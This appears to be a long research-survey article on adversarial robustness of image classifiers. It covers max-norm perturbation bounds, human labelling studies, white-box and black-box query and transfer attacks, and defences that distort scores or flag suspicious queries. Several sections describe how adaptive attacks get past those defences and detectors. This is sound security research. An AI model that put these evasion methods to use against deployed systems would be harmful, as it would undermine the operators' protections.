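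The label assumption also gives a reason to prefer the max norm to the alternatives, at least for handwritten digits. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) presents an MNIST 7 and an MNIST 9 that are only 3.21 apart in the Euclidean norm. Brightening every pixel of a digit by 0.3 leaves it legible but can produce a Euclidean change of up to 8.4. A Euclidean limit that allowed the brightening would therefore also let an attacker replace the 7 with the 9. In the max norm, the 7 and the 9 are 0.996 apart, almost as far as two images can be, so a limit of 0.3 allows the brightening and rules out the replacement. Goodfellow adds that other examples favour some of the other norms.

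### A box with distant corners

Under a max-norm limit, each value can move within its own interval independently of the others. The permitted images form a square with two values, a cube with three, and a box with 2^3,072 corners with 3,072. Because of this shape, projection in PGD only requires clipping each value to its interval, and FGSM lands on a corner.

The corners of the box are much further from the original image than the centres of its faces. At the centre of a face, only one value has changed, by 8/255, so the Euclidean change is 0.031. At a corner, all 3,072 values have changed by that amount, which gives the Euclidean change of about 1.74 mentioned earlier (8/255 × √3072), about 55 times as much. A random point in the box is typically about 1.00 from the original image. The gap between corners and face centres widens as images get larger. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels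 has 150,528 values, so even at 4/255 a corner is 6.1 away. A small max-norm budget therefore allows a large total change if the attacker spreads it over the whole picture.

### Why researchers like the box

Checking an altered image against the limit takes only a subtraction and doesn't require asking people what they see. The limit is also the same for every image and model, so two laboratories that test different defences at 8/255 let attackers change each pixel by the same maximum amount. For these reasons, norm-bounded tests are still standard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026), for example, evaluates a new defence on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with the RobustBench benchmark.

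The box makes proofs possible too. Because each input value has a known lower and upper limit, one can work out limits for everything the network calculates from it. Suppose an invented classifier has the inputs x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4. It calculates h = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and it gives the correct label as long as the score 0.5 − h is positive. With a budget of 0.1:

- x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5
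- x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.3
- h lies between 0 and 0.3
- the score lies between 0.2 and 0.5

The score cannot become negative, so no permitted change alters the label. These four lines are a complete proof covering infinitely many inputs. In a large network, these intervals usually become too wide to prove anything unless training keeps them narrow, but more elaborate verification methods start from the same limits. No such calculation exists for "every change that a person would consider harmless".

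### What the bound leaves out

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) inferred a common set of rules from well over fifty papers on defences. Under these rules, which leave out a good deal, the attacker receives an image drawn from the data and may make any change to it within a norm limit.

The attacker cannot choose the starting image. Robust accuracy is therefore an average over the test set and, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, not a worst-case guarantee. If a model's robust accuracy is 75%, an attacker who can choose the image can pick one of the 25% of test images on which the model fails.

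The rules also give the attacker direct control of every pixel, an assumption that Carlini and colleagues describe as common and often implicit. Someone who alters a physical object cannot set each pixel exactly, because lighting, distance and the camera also affect the image.

The max norm treats all pixels equally and measures only the largest change. Once an attacker has changed one value by eight levels, changing the other 3,071 by the same amount does not increase the max norm. But the visibility of a change depends heavily on where it falls. Cornelius and colleagues show two altered ImageNet photographs with the same max-norm change of 16/255. The change is easy to see in a picture of a mountain and invisible in a picture of a koala (perhaps because fur hides small irregularities), although the change to the koala picture is larger in the Euclidean norm.

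A max-norm bound also gives every image the same budget, even though some images are much closer than others to another class. A short stroke turns a 4 with a nearly closed top into a 9, but turning a 1 into an 8 takes far more ink.

The norm also stands in for human perception, which depends on more than the two images. Gilmer and colleagues mention the observer's available time and motivation to look for differences.

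### Harmless changes outside the box

Using a norm as a proxy for perception causes errors in both directions, because closeness in the norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018, *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*).

Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a picture sideways by one pixel. People would barely notice, but wherever the picture has a sharp edge between black and white, some black pixels turn white, so the max-norm change is 1, the largest possible.

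Sharif and colleagues measured how much two small colour images changed when another research group slightly rotated and shifted them. The max-norm changes were at least 0.87, almost 28 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and the Euclidean changes were at least 15.83. The altered images still looked like a dog and a horse, but the network classified them as a cat and a truck. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that networks trained against max-norm changes are still vulnerable to small rotations and shifts.

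### Changes inside the box that alter the label

Sharif and colleagues then tested the opposite error on 399 people recruited online. Each participant saw 25 images and chose one of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw versions altered to fool only a neural network, and a third saw versions altered, within roughly the same limit, to fool people as well.

For the max norm, the researchers used 100 CIFAR-10 images and a limit of 0.1. They ran PGD against the robust network that Mądry and colleagues had published, and after each step they adjusted the image to change its structural similarity to the original. This measure agrees fairly well with human judgements of image quality. They increased the similarity for the second group and reduced it for the third. They ran comparable studies for the other two norms.

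| Size of the change | People's accuracy, unaltered images | Altered to fool only the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero norm, 4–5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Euclidean norm, 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Max norm, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Changes within the limits set for all three norms misled people, so this weakness is not specific to the max norm. But the max-norm limit of 0.1 is about three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people with smaller limits.

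On MNIST, even changes within the usual budget can make people label an image differently. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) first showed this in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, and the same five researchers extended the work a year later in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). They were concerned that a robust model has to give the same answer everywhere in the box, so it has to be wrong wherever the true label changes within it. They call an image an invariance-based adversarial example if its true label differs from the original's but the model's answer does not.

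Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that first converts every pixel to black or white, with the cut-off at 0.5. It is highly robust in the max norm, because a black pixel is still converted to black after its brightness increases by 0.4. But a person can see a grey stroke with a brightness of 0.4, and a few such strokes can turn a 1 into a 4. The preprocessing turns these strokes black, which removes them before the image reaches the network.

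To find such images automatically, the researchers took a test digit and searched the training set for the nearest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. They then moved the test digit towards that image as far as the perturbation limit allowed. This procedure does not use the model under test. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of these people agreed on a new label.

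| Max-norm budget on MNIST | New label, automatic alteration | New label, alteration by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The evaluators were reliable on ordinary digits, giving unanimous answers for 98 of 100 unaltered images. The results are also compatible with the observation that people can read MNIST digits through noise of 0.3. Random noise changes pixels without regard to the digit's shape, whereas these alterations change pixels where another digit would have ink.

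A classifier that agreed with people about every MNIST image would correctly change its answer somewhere in the box for about 21% of the digits. The usual scoring would count each of these digits as a failure because it uses the original label, so the classifier's robust accuracy at 0.3 would be at most about 79%. This figure is rough because the sample had only 100 digits. The network from the MNIST challenge was 88% accurate under the strongest listed attack, so it probably scores higher than a classifier that always agreed with people would.

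### Robust models that miss the change

Tramèr and colleagues ran several models on the digits whose human label had changed. At a bound of 0.3, an undefended network's predictions matched the new label in 33% of cases, while those of a network trained with PGD at that bound never did.

They also tested a certified model, which was proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under every max-norm change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered automatically within this limit, its answer matched the original label 96% of the time but the evaluators' label only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with the evaluators 12% of the time, about the same as guessing. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees only that the model will keep giving the original label, which is no longer right for many of these images.

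Among networks trained with PGD at budgets from 0 to 0.4, those trained at larger budgets agreed less often with people on the altered digits. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended network did.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a model can ignore such changes and still do well on ordinary test images because tidy datasets contain clues that are both predictive and extremely hard to disturb. In MNIST, for example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good sign that the digit is an 8, and changes of up to 0.4 hardly affect this number. The number presumably means very little for handwriting in general. Randomly rotating and shifting the digits during training made the models agree with people more often, although at large budgets they remained worse than the undefended network.

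### The human study at 8/255

Tramèr and colleagues doubted that the problem was limited to MNIST, even though its budget is far larger than those used for photographs. They cited work in which a change of 16/255 was enough to make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and other work in which changes of 32/255 blended one CIFAR-10 class into another. They thought the trade-off was not yet apparent on harder image tasks only because nobody could train sufficiently robust models for them.

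Four years later, such models existed for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time. The network misclassified the other 2,629 test images, some without any attack and the rest under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of these images and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people later labelled the clean versions.

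The people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, which was 25% lower than their accuracy on the clean versions. The researchers treated an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, which suggests that the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class. The rest of the invalid images were too ambiguous to show anything clearly.

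| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated human average | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The human averages are based on the assumption that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the averages also don't show how people would perform against attacks designed to fool humans, because these attacks targeted the network. The three labellers were a small and unusual sample because they all came from the research team, though anyone can try a selection of the images in an online quiz.

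Some independent evidence supports a limit near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to the results of many training runs with different amounts of data and computing power, and these curves level off at about the same accuracy.

The number of invalid images could well be higher, because nobody searched for label-changing alterations to the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly. On MNIST at 0.4, a person with an image editor found more than twice as many label-changing alterations as the automatic procedure. Whether a box contains a label-changing image depends only on the box and on human judgement, but the model affects whether an attack finds one. A weak model misclassifies altered images long before they resemble another class. Against a robust model, an attack may have to create that resemblance to succeed, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence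 that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily.

### Why a different budget or measure does not solve it

Lowering the budget excludes more label-changing images, but also more harmless changes. By Sharif and colleagues' measurements, a budget would have to be at least 0.87 to include their rotated and shifted images but below 0.1 to exclude their misleading CIFAR-10 images, so no single budget could do both.

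Tramèr and colleagues turn this into a general argument. They call a distance measure "aligned" if, for every image, all images with the same true label are closer than all images with a different one. If a measure is not aligned, some image x has a differently labelled neighbour at least as close as some image y that shares x's label. A budget that excludes the neighbour also excludes y, so a model that is robust within the budget may still misclassify y. If the budget includes the neighbour, robustness requires the model to misclassify the neighbour.

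They also prove that constructing an aligned measure is as hard as solving the classification task. Given such a measure, one could store a single labelled example of each class and assign every new image to the class of the nearest example. By the definition of alignment, this would always be right. We therefore cannot construct a perfect perturbation set for a task until we can already solve that task.

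Imperfect improvements are possible, but the obvious candidates have their own problems. Structural similarity, which scores identical images at 1, gives the harmlessly rotated horse and its original only 0.36. Sharif and colleagues also swapped two actors' faces in a photograph, and the result scored 0.95, higher than the same photograph with random noise (0.87). Setting a separate budget for each image would help, but without an automatic way to choose it, people might have to judge every image. Allowing small rotations as well as small max-norm changes would admit more harmless images, but the set would still contain the label-changing ones.

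### The case for keeping a simple test

Many of the researchers who use the max-norm bound accept most of this criticism. Carlini and colleagues describe norm-bounded threat models as "highly limited". They argue that a model that fails a norm-bounded test will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, although passing does not show that it can withstand them. Working on a well-defined problem is therefore useful even if it is not the problem one ultimately cares about. Jacobsen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Carlini paper, agree that norm robustness is a useful benchmark task.

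The strength of this argument depends on the budget. If every change in the box preserves the true label, an attacker allowed any label-preserving change can use the whole box, so a model that fails inside it also fails against that attacker. At 1/255, labels are almost certainly preserved. At 8/255, the human study found label-changing perturbations for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and at 0.3 the evaluators' answers changed for about a fifth of the MNIST digits. Some of the failures counted at these budgets are therefore not mistakes by the model.

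High scores can be misleading for the same reason. If the study's 727 images have lost their original label, any CIFAR-10 model with a true robust accuracy above 92.73% at 8/255 must give some altered images a label that people would no longer accept.

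## What do white-box and black-box add to a max-norm bound?

A max-norm bound limits what the attacker may do to an image, while "white-box" and "black-box" describe what the attacker knows about the model. A threat model needs both. For example, researchers can claim that a defence is robust within a max-norm bound, but only against black-box attackers.

The grid below combines two bounds with four levels of access. Each cell is a separate threat model, with one example attack.

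| The attacker has | Max norm, up to 8/255 | Euclidean norm, up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The parameters | Calculate the gradient and move every value in the direction of its sign | Calculate the gradient and change values most where it is steepest |
| Output scores | Shift a random square of pixels by up to 8/255, and keep the shift if the correct class loses ground | Estimate the gradient from the scores of slightly altered images, and step along it |
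| The top label only | Try patterns of +8/255 and −8/255 until the label changes | Start from a misclassified picture and move it to within 0.5 of the original |
| No queries | Run max-norm PGD on another model and submit the result | Run Euclidean PGD on another model and submit the result |

The permitted images depend only on the column, and the attacker's knowledge depends only on the row, decreasing from top to bottom.

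### Four levels of access

The first three levels form a strict order. In *SoK*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) say that one kind of information dominates another if an efficient algorithm can calculate the second from the first. Parameters dominate scores, because an attacker who has the parameters can run the model. Scores dominate the top label, because the attacker can pick the class with the highest score. The reverse does not hold. For example, an attacker who sees only the label "cat" cannot tell whether the model gave that class a score of 51% or 99%.

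An attacker without queries is not always the weakest in this order, because they may have the training data, which an attacker with queries may lack. Dong and colleagues assume that transfer attackers have the training data and other papers assume that they don't, but all of them call the attacker black-box. Fenaux and Kerschbaum therefore record the attacker's knowledge of the model, the data, the training process and the defence separately. They argue that researchers have long neglected this part of the threat model, which makes attacks hard to compare.

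Each level has its own standard tests. With the parameters, evaluators usually run PGD. With scores only, they can estimate the gradient that PGD needs. NES, short for natural evolution strategies, is a well-known method of this kind. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give a common form of the estimate:

g ≈ (1/m) Σⱼ [(f(x + μuⱼ) − f(x)) / μ] · uⱼ

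Here f is the margin, u₁ to uₘ are random directions and μ is a small step. Suppose a step of μ = 0.01 along one direction u lowers the margin from 0.60 to 0.58. The slope in that direction is −0.02/0.01 = −2, so this probe contributes −2u to the sum. One probe gives little information about the full gradient, but the average over many approximates it. The attacker then runs PGD with this estimate in place of the true gradient.

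The Square Attack also uses scores but does not estimate a gradient. It changes the values in a randomly placed square, queries the model for new scores, and keeps the change only if the margin has fallen. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) tested their defence only against this attack, because a recent benchmark had found it the strongest of its kind.

An attacker who sees only labels cannot tell whether a change has shrunk the margin, and most small changes leave the label the same. The Boundary Attack avoids this problem by starting from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise. It moves this image towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. The evaluator then compares the final distance from the original with the budget. Dong and colleagues could use this attack only for the Euclidean norm, but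 later label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump also have max-norm versions.

Without queries, the attacker needs a substitute model for the same task, which they train or download. They run PGD or a similar attack on the substitute and submit the resulting images to the target, hoping that these fool it too.

### What a query budget measures

A query budget is the number of times the attacker may submit an input to the model while attacking one image. It limits the resources the attack uses and the attacker's exposure to detection, not the size of the change to the image. Dong and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries, Fu and colleagues 2,500 and Javeri and colleagues 1,000. If NES uses 50 probes per step, each step takes 51 queries, so a budget of 1,000 allows only 19 steps.

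A query limit is easier to justify than a limit on gradient steps, because queries go through the defender's server, which can reject them.

A claim of robustness to query attacks means little without the number of queries, because that number can decide the result. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tested a defended CIFAR-10 network with the Square Attack and measured 55.2% accuracy after 100 queries per image and 8.8% after 1,000.

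Many papers also report the average number of queries per successful attack, which can be misleading because it leaves out failed attacks. Javeri and colleagues ran the max-norm Square Attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and succeeded on 99.38% of images, after 112 queries on average. With their defence in place, the success rate fell to 30.71% and the average to 11 queries. The average fell because it now covered only the images that were still easy to break, not because the defence reduced the number of queries an attack needed.

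### The same network attacked with different gradients

In experiments on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues showed how much the source of the gradients matters when the bound stays the same. They attacked their robust network at a bound of 8/255 using gradients from the network itself, from an independently trained copy, and from a copy trained only on ordinary images. Without an attack, the network's accuracy was 87.3%.

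| Source of the gradients | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | 30 steps, Carlini and Wagner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 56.1% | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| Independently trained copy | 67.0% | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| Copy trained on ordinary images | 85.6% | 86.0% | not reported |

Seven-step PGD lowered the network's accuracy by 37.3 percentage points when it used the network's own gradients, 23.1 when it used those of the independent copy, and 1.3 when it used those of the ordinarily trained copy. The 30-step attack was the strongest of the three attacks with full access but the weakest when it used the independent copy.

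An evaluator who tried only the ordinarily trained copy might conclude that transfer attacks are harmless. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) later confirmed that the substitute's training matters a great deal. It compared an ordinary and a robust version of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The two versions have the same architecture, but PGD images made on the ordinary version fooled that version 100% of the time and the robust one 0.4% of the time. Images made on the robust version fooled the ordinary one only 5.6% of the time.

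*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern across many attacks. On CIFAR-10, substitutes without a defence reduced the accuracy of undefended targets by 49.20 points more, on average, than the best defended substitute did. Against defended targets, even the weakest defended substitute reduced accuracy by 4.61 points more than the undefended ones did. An attacker therefore gains from knowing whether the target has a defence, even without knowing any of the target's parameters. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude from their survey that knowledge of the training data or process can make transfer attacks almost as effective as attacks with access to the model.

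### Why white-box robustness covers black-box attackers

Robust accuracy is defined over every change in the perturbation set, so it does not depend on what an attacker knows. Knowledge affects only how easily the attacker finds a change that fools the model, if one exists. A white-box attacker can also copy any black-box attack by running the model to get scores or labels, or by training a substitute. True white-box robustness therefore implies black-box robustness, as Carlini and colleagues note, provided the bound and the attacker's goal are the same.

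These measurements by Dong and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show that the converse is false. BIM is PGD without a random start, and NATTACK is another attack that uses scores. The defence in the last column adds random noise inside the network and averages its predictions.

| Attack | Undefended | Trained with PGD | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, white-box | 0.0% | 48.3% | 23.5% |
| BIM, transfer | 70.3% | 70.2% | 60.0% |
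| NES, scores | 0.0% | 65.5% | 79.7% |
| NATTACK, scores | 0.0% | 48.6% | 48.6% |

Under NES, the noise defence appears to be the best of the three by a wide margin. Dong and colleagues think this is because its random predictions make NES's gradient estimates useless. Their white-box attack allowed for the randomness by using the expected gradient and brought accuracy down to 23.5%. NATTACK had the same access as NES and still found many more adversarial examples, so the 79.7% overestimates robustness even to attackers who see only the model's scores.

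The transfer row is just as misleading, because it makes the undefended network look as robust as the one trained with PGD. The choice of substitute probably explains much of this resemblance. Dong and colleagues attacked both networks with images made on a robust model, which is a poor substitute when the target is undefended. Sitawarin and colleagues tried many substitutes, and their best transfer attack reduced the accuracy of their own undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0.0%.

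White-box robustness implies black-box robustness only for the true values. Measured accuracies can come out the other way round if the white-box attack searches badly. Against TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, NATTACK left 55.8% accuracy and white-box BIM left 56.8%. (Evaluators use such reversals as a check for gradient masking.)

### What a defender may keep secret

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply the same principle to machine learning. They accept that an attacker may lack the model's parameters, but consider it unreasonable to assume that the attacker doesn't know the defence algorithm. So a black-box attacker still knows which defence is in place. They see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and say that resisting such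 an attacker is only a bare minimum.

Defenders may still keep some information secret, as cryptographers do with keys. Carlini and colleagues set two tests for this:

- The secret must be easy to replace, so that the defender can quickly generate a new one after a leak.
- The secret must not be extractable, so that an attacker who queries the system learns nothing about it.

If the model draws new random numbers for each input, they pass both tests as long as the attacker knows their distribution. A single random vector that the defender adds to every output fails the second test, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

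A model's parameters are hard to replace and hard to keep secret. The defender can train a new copy, but training is expensive, and an attack built on one copy may still work on another, as it did in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. Queries also leak information about the parameters. An attacker can estimate gradients from the model's scores, or use its answers to label training data for a substitute model. Keeping the parameters on a server makes attacks harder, but it is a much weaker protection than a cryptographic key.

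### The case for claiming less

Sitawarin and colleagues argue that black-box claims are worth making anyway. They consider the white-box attacker unrealistic for many systems, and defending against one lowers accuracy on clean images. Their undefended CIFAR-10 network classifies 96.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 85.3% for the best white-box defence with the same architecture. An operator who hosts the model can keep its weights private, hide the scores, limit the query rate and monitor for suspicious queries. Sitawarin and colleagues propose using such measures against query attacks and training the model to resist the attacks these measures cannot stop, mainly transfer attacks.

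In Sitawarin and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has full access to every public model for the same task. The attacker can submit images to the target, but cannot search by repeated queries, and cannot train or fine-tune their own model. The researchers consider this threat model realistic for tasks such as authentication, where a single failure can expose the attacker.

Their defence, PubDef, trains a network on PGD images made with a few public models. For CIFAR-10 they chose four: an ordinary model, one robust in the max norm, one robust in the Euclidean norm, and one robust to corrupted images. They then attacked the network with every pairing of 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms and reported the worst of the 264 results.

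| Max-norm transfer attacks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best white-box defence | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10, PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, best white-box defence | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| ImageNet, PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef did well against attacks it had not seen in training. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 90.3% under the four attacks used in training and at worst 88.6% under the other 260. Attacks that combined four public models were no more effective.

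These tests were broad, but they used existing algorithms that were not designed to defeat PubDef. An obvious adaptive attack is to train a copy of the defended network and run PGD on the copy, but the threat model excludes this. That exclusion is the threat model's weakest assumption, because a defender can limit queries but cannot stop anyone from training a model. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a well-financed attacker could probably train a copy by paying annotators to label images or by using the target itself to label them.

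White-box PGD, which is outside PubDef's threat model, reduces its accuracy to 0%, so PubDef is suitable only where the weights stay secret. Sitawarin and colleagues warn that attackers can recover the weights of a model that runs on users' devices, and cite a study that did this to Google's phishing-page filter.

The drop to 8.8% under 1,000 queries matters more, because hosted models do receive queries. When Sitawarin and colleagues also added random noise to each input, PubDef kept 79.8% accuracy under this attack, but its clean accuracy fell to 88.9%. Much of that protection came from the noise, which raised the undefended network's accuracy from 0.2% to 66.2%. An attacker can remove some of the noise by averaging several answers for each image, but this requires more queries.

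### Defences that distort the scores

Many defences against query attacks change the model's output scores but not its labels. They require no retraining and do not reduce clean accuracy, but an attacker who knows about the distortion can adjust the attack to account for it.

A 2022 defence called AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers) makes an attacker's progress look like failure. Its linear version divides the margin into intervals of length 6 and reverses each one. In the lowest interval it reports 6 minus the true margin, so 5 appears as 1 and 4 appears as 2. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees the reported margin rise and discards the change. But an attacker who knows about the reversal keeps the changes that raise the reported margin. After reviewers pointed this out, AAA's developers added a version based on a sine curve, in which rising and falling stretches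 alternate.

Fu and colleagues defeated much of this protection with a simple change to the Square Attack. The modified attack lowers the reported margin until it stops making progress, then raises it until it gets stuck again, and keeps alternating. They also proposed a defence, Dashed Line Defense, which makes the reported margin jump between two branches, so that a lower value may mean either progress or a setback. They tried simulated annealing against this defence, which sometimes accepts a change that looks worse. The table gives their results for one ImageNet network at a max-norm budget of 0.05, with 2,500 queries, on 1,000 images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

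| Defence | Standard Square Attack | Switching direction | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 6.9% | 61.5% |
| AAA, linear | 79.9% | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| AAA, sine | 61.7% | 41.5% | 62.6% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 76.4% | 77.7% | 66.3% |

Fu and colleagues treat 66.3% accuracy as the worst case for their defence. But simulated annealing is a poor attack here, since it leaves even the undefended network with 61.5% accuracy, while the standard attack leaves it with 3.1%. The 66.3% is therefore weak evidence of how well Dashed Line Defense would work against a strong attack built for it.

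The adaptive tests of other recent defences have similar gaps. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the raw scores by a new random factor for each query, and introduces Pendulum, an adaptive attack on AAA. Javeri and colleagues' defence reports probabilities chosen so that the implied gradient points away from the true one. They tested all three defences on an ImageNet network with two adaptive versions of the Square Attack, one that averages ten answers and one that uses Pendulum. The more effective version succeeded against AAA on 40.53% of images, random scaling on 36.19% and their own defence on 30.12%.

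Neither version is tailored to their defence. Averaging removes randomness, which their defence does not have, and Pendulum exploits the pattern of AAA. The ordinary max-norm Square Attack had fooled the same defended network on 33.83% of images, though Javeri and colleagues do not state which norm the adaptive versions used, so the figures may not be directly comparable. An adaptive attack that does no better than the standard one gives little reason for confidence in the defence.

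Dashed Line Defense and the defence by Javeri and colleagues share a more basic limit. They do not change any labels, so every adversarial example within the bound remains. An attacker who receives scores also receives the top label, and can ignore the scores and run a label-only attack. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method neither helps nor hurts against such attacks. At most, these defences force the attacker to use a method that usually needs more queries, and the number of extra queries is falling. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports a label-only attack that had a higher success rate and needed fewer queries than its competitors on adversarially trained networks. It also tests the attack on commercial services.

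### Defences that look for suspicious queries

A defender can try to detect attacks that need many queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) pointed out in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that earlier defences had judged each input on its own, although the operator of a hosted model can store previous ones. Query attacks submit many near-copies of one image, so a stateful defence compares each new query with stored ones and flags it if it is too similar. They also introduced "query blinding", a class of attacks designed to get past such detectors.

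Later detectors were also vulnerable to adaptive attacks. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) describes an attack that uses some queries to learn how the detector measures similarity, then chooses others that stay below its threshold while still making progress. This attack was much more effective than standard attacks and query blinding against four detectors, including Blacklight. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes this weakness to comparing queries one pair at a time, which lets an attacker avoid a match by tuning the size and direction of each change. A randomised version of the 2026 label-only attack also evades Blacklight.

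A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off and derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of detectors. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives stills from a security camera as an example of harmless queries that are nearly identical. It adds that an attacker with several accounts can avoid detectors that track each account separately. A transfer attacker may need only one query per image, so the detector has no earlier near-copies to compare it with.

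## Does max-norm robustness protect against realistic attackers?

Max-norm robustness protects only against attackers who change no input value by more than the bound. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that most real attackers have no reason to stay within it. Goodfellow, who co-wrote that paper, had helped to introduce norm-bounded tests in 2014 as a toy problem that was easy to score. He hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best defences optimised the test score directly, and their robustness did not seem to carry over.

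### What an attacker may submit

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by the inputs they are free to use, from the tightest rule to the loosest.

| Kind of input | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Change a given input in ways that nobody could detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Change a given input visibly, as long as it still shows the same thing | Pirated stream of a boxing match |
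| Non-suspicious input | Submit anything that looks genuine to a person | Disguise worn past a camera and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Submit anything that carries a certain message or does a certain job | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Submit anything | Unlocking a stolen phone |

A pirate who streams a pay-per-view match has to get past software that compares the stream with the original. Viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with cropping, a wide border or a recording of somebody's television screen, and pirates already use such tricks. Cropping moves every edge in the picture, so the max-norm change can be close to the largest possible.

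Spammers who put their text in an image compose the whole image to get past the filter, so there is no original from which to measure a distance. A thief trying to get past the face-recognition lock on a stolen phone has even more freedom, because the thief doesn't have to fool a human observer. The thief can hold up a mask, a photograph or any other physical object that fits in front of the camera.

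The right category can depend on whether human observers are present. A banned visitor can wear anything that fools the camera at an unguarded entrance, but if guards patrol it, the disguise must also look like an ordinary uncovered face.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attackers would need to make indistinguishable changes. They found no compelling example, though they leave open that one might turn up later. Of their categories of attack, this is the one that norm-bounded tests come closest to, and the only one without an example. Subtle changes can often help an attacker escape detection for longer or deny the attack more easily, but an attacker who cannot find a subtle change that works can still use an obvious one.

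### The stop sign and other common examples

Papers on defences often mention an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that this attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Both methods work in any light and from any angle and require no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the cars' designers have to deal with missing signs anyway.

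They raise similar objections to other examples. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets could alter a number plate so that software misreads it, but a person may review the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes the plate would defeat the reviewer too. A forger could alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount, but the bank will reverse the payment sooner if the amount on the cheque doesn't match the transaction.

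These arguments give reasons why attackers are unlikely to choose max-norm attacks on such systems, but they don't show that the attacks would fail.

### Attacks that change nothing

Some attackers don't need to alter an input. Gilmer and colleagues describe the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs and hopes the model gets one wrong. They illustrate this with a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Users posted pictures that had fooled it, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

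Many max-norm defences reduce accuracy on clean images, which makes it easier for an attacker to find an error by submitting random test images. The undefended CIFAR-10 network of Sitawarin and colleagues misclassified 3.7% of clean images, and the best white-box defence with the same architecture misclassified 14.7%. The attacker would need about 27 attempts on average to find an error in the first network and about seven in the second. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence that increases ordinary errors should be assumed to make the system less secure unless its designers can show otherwise.

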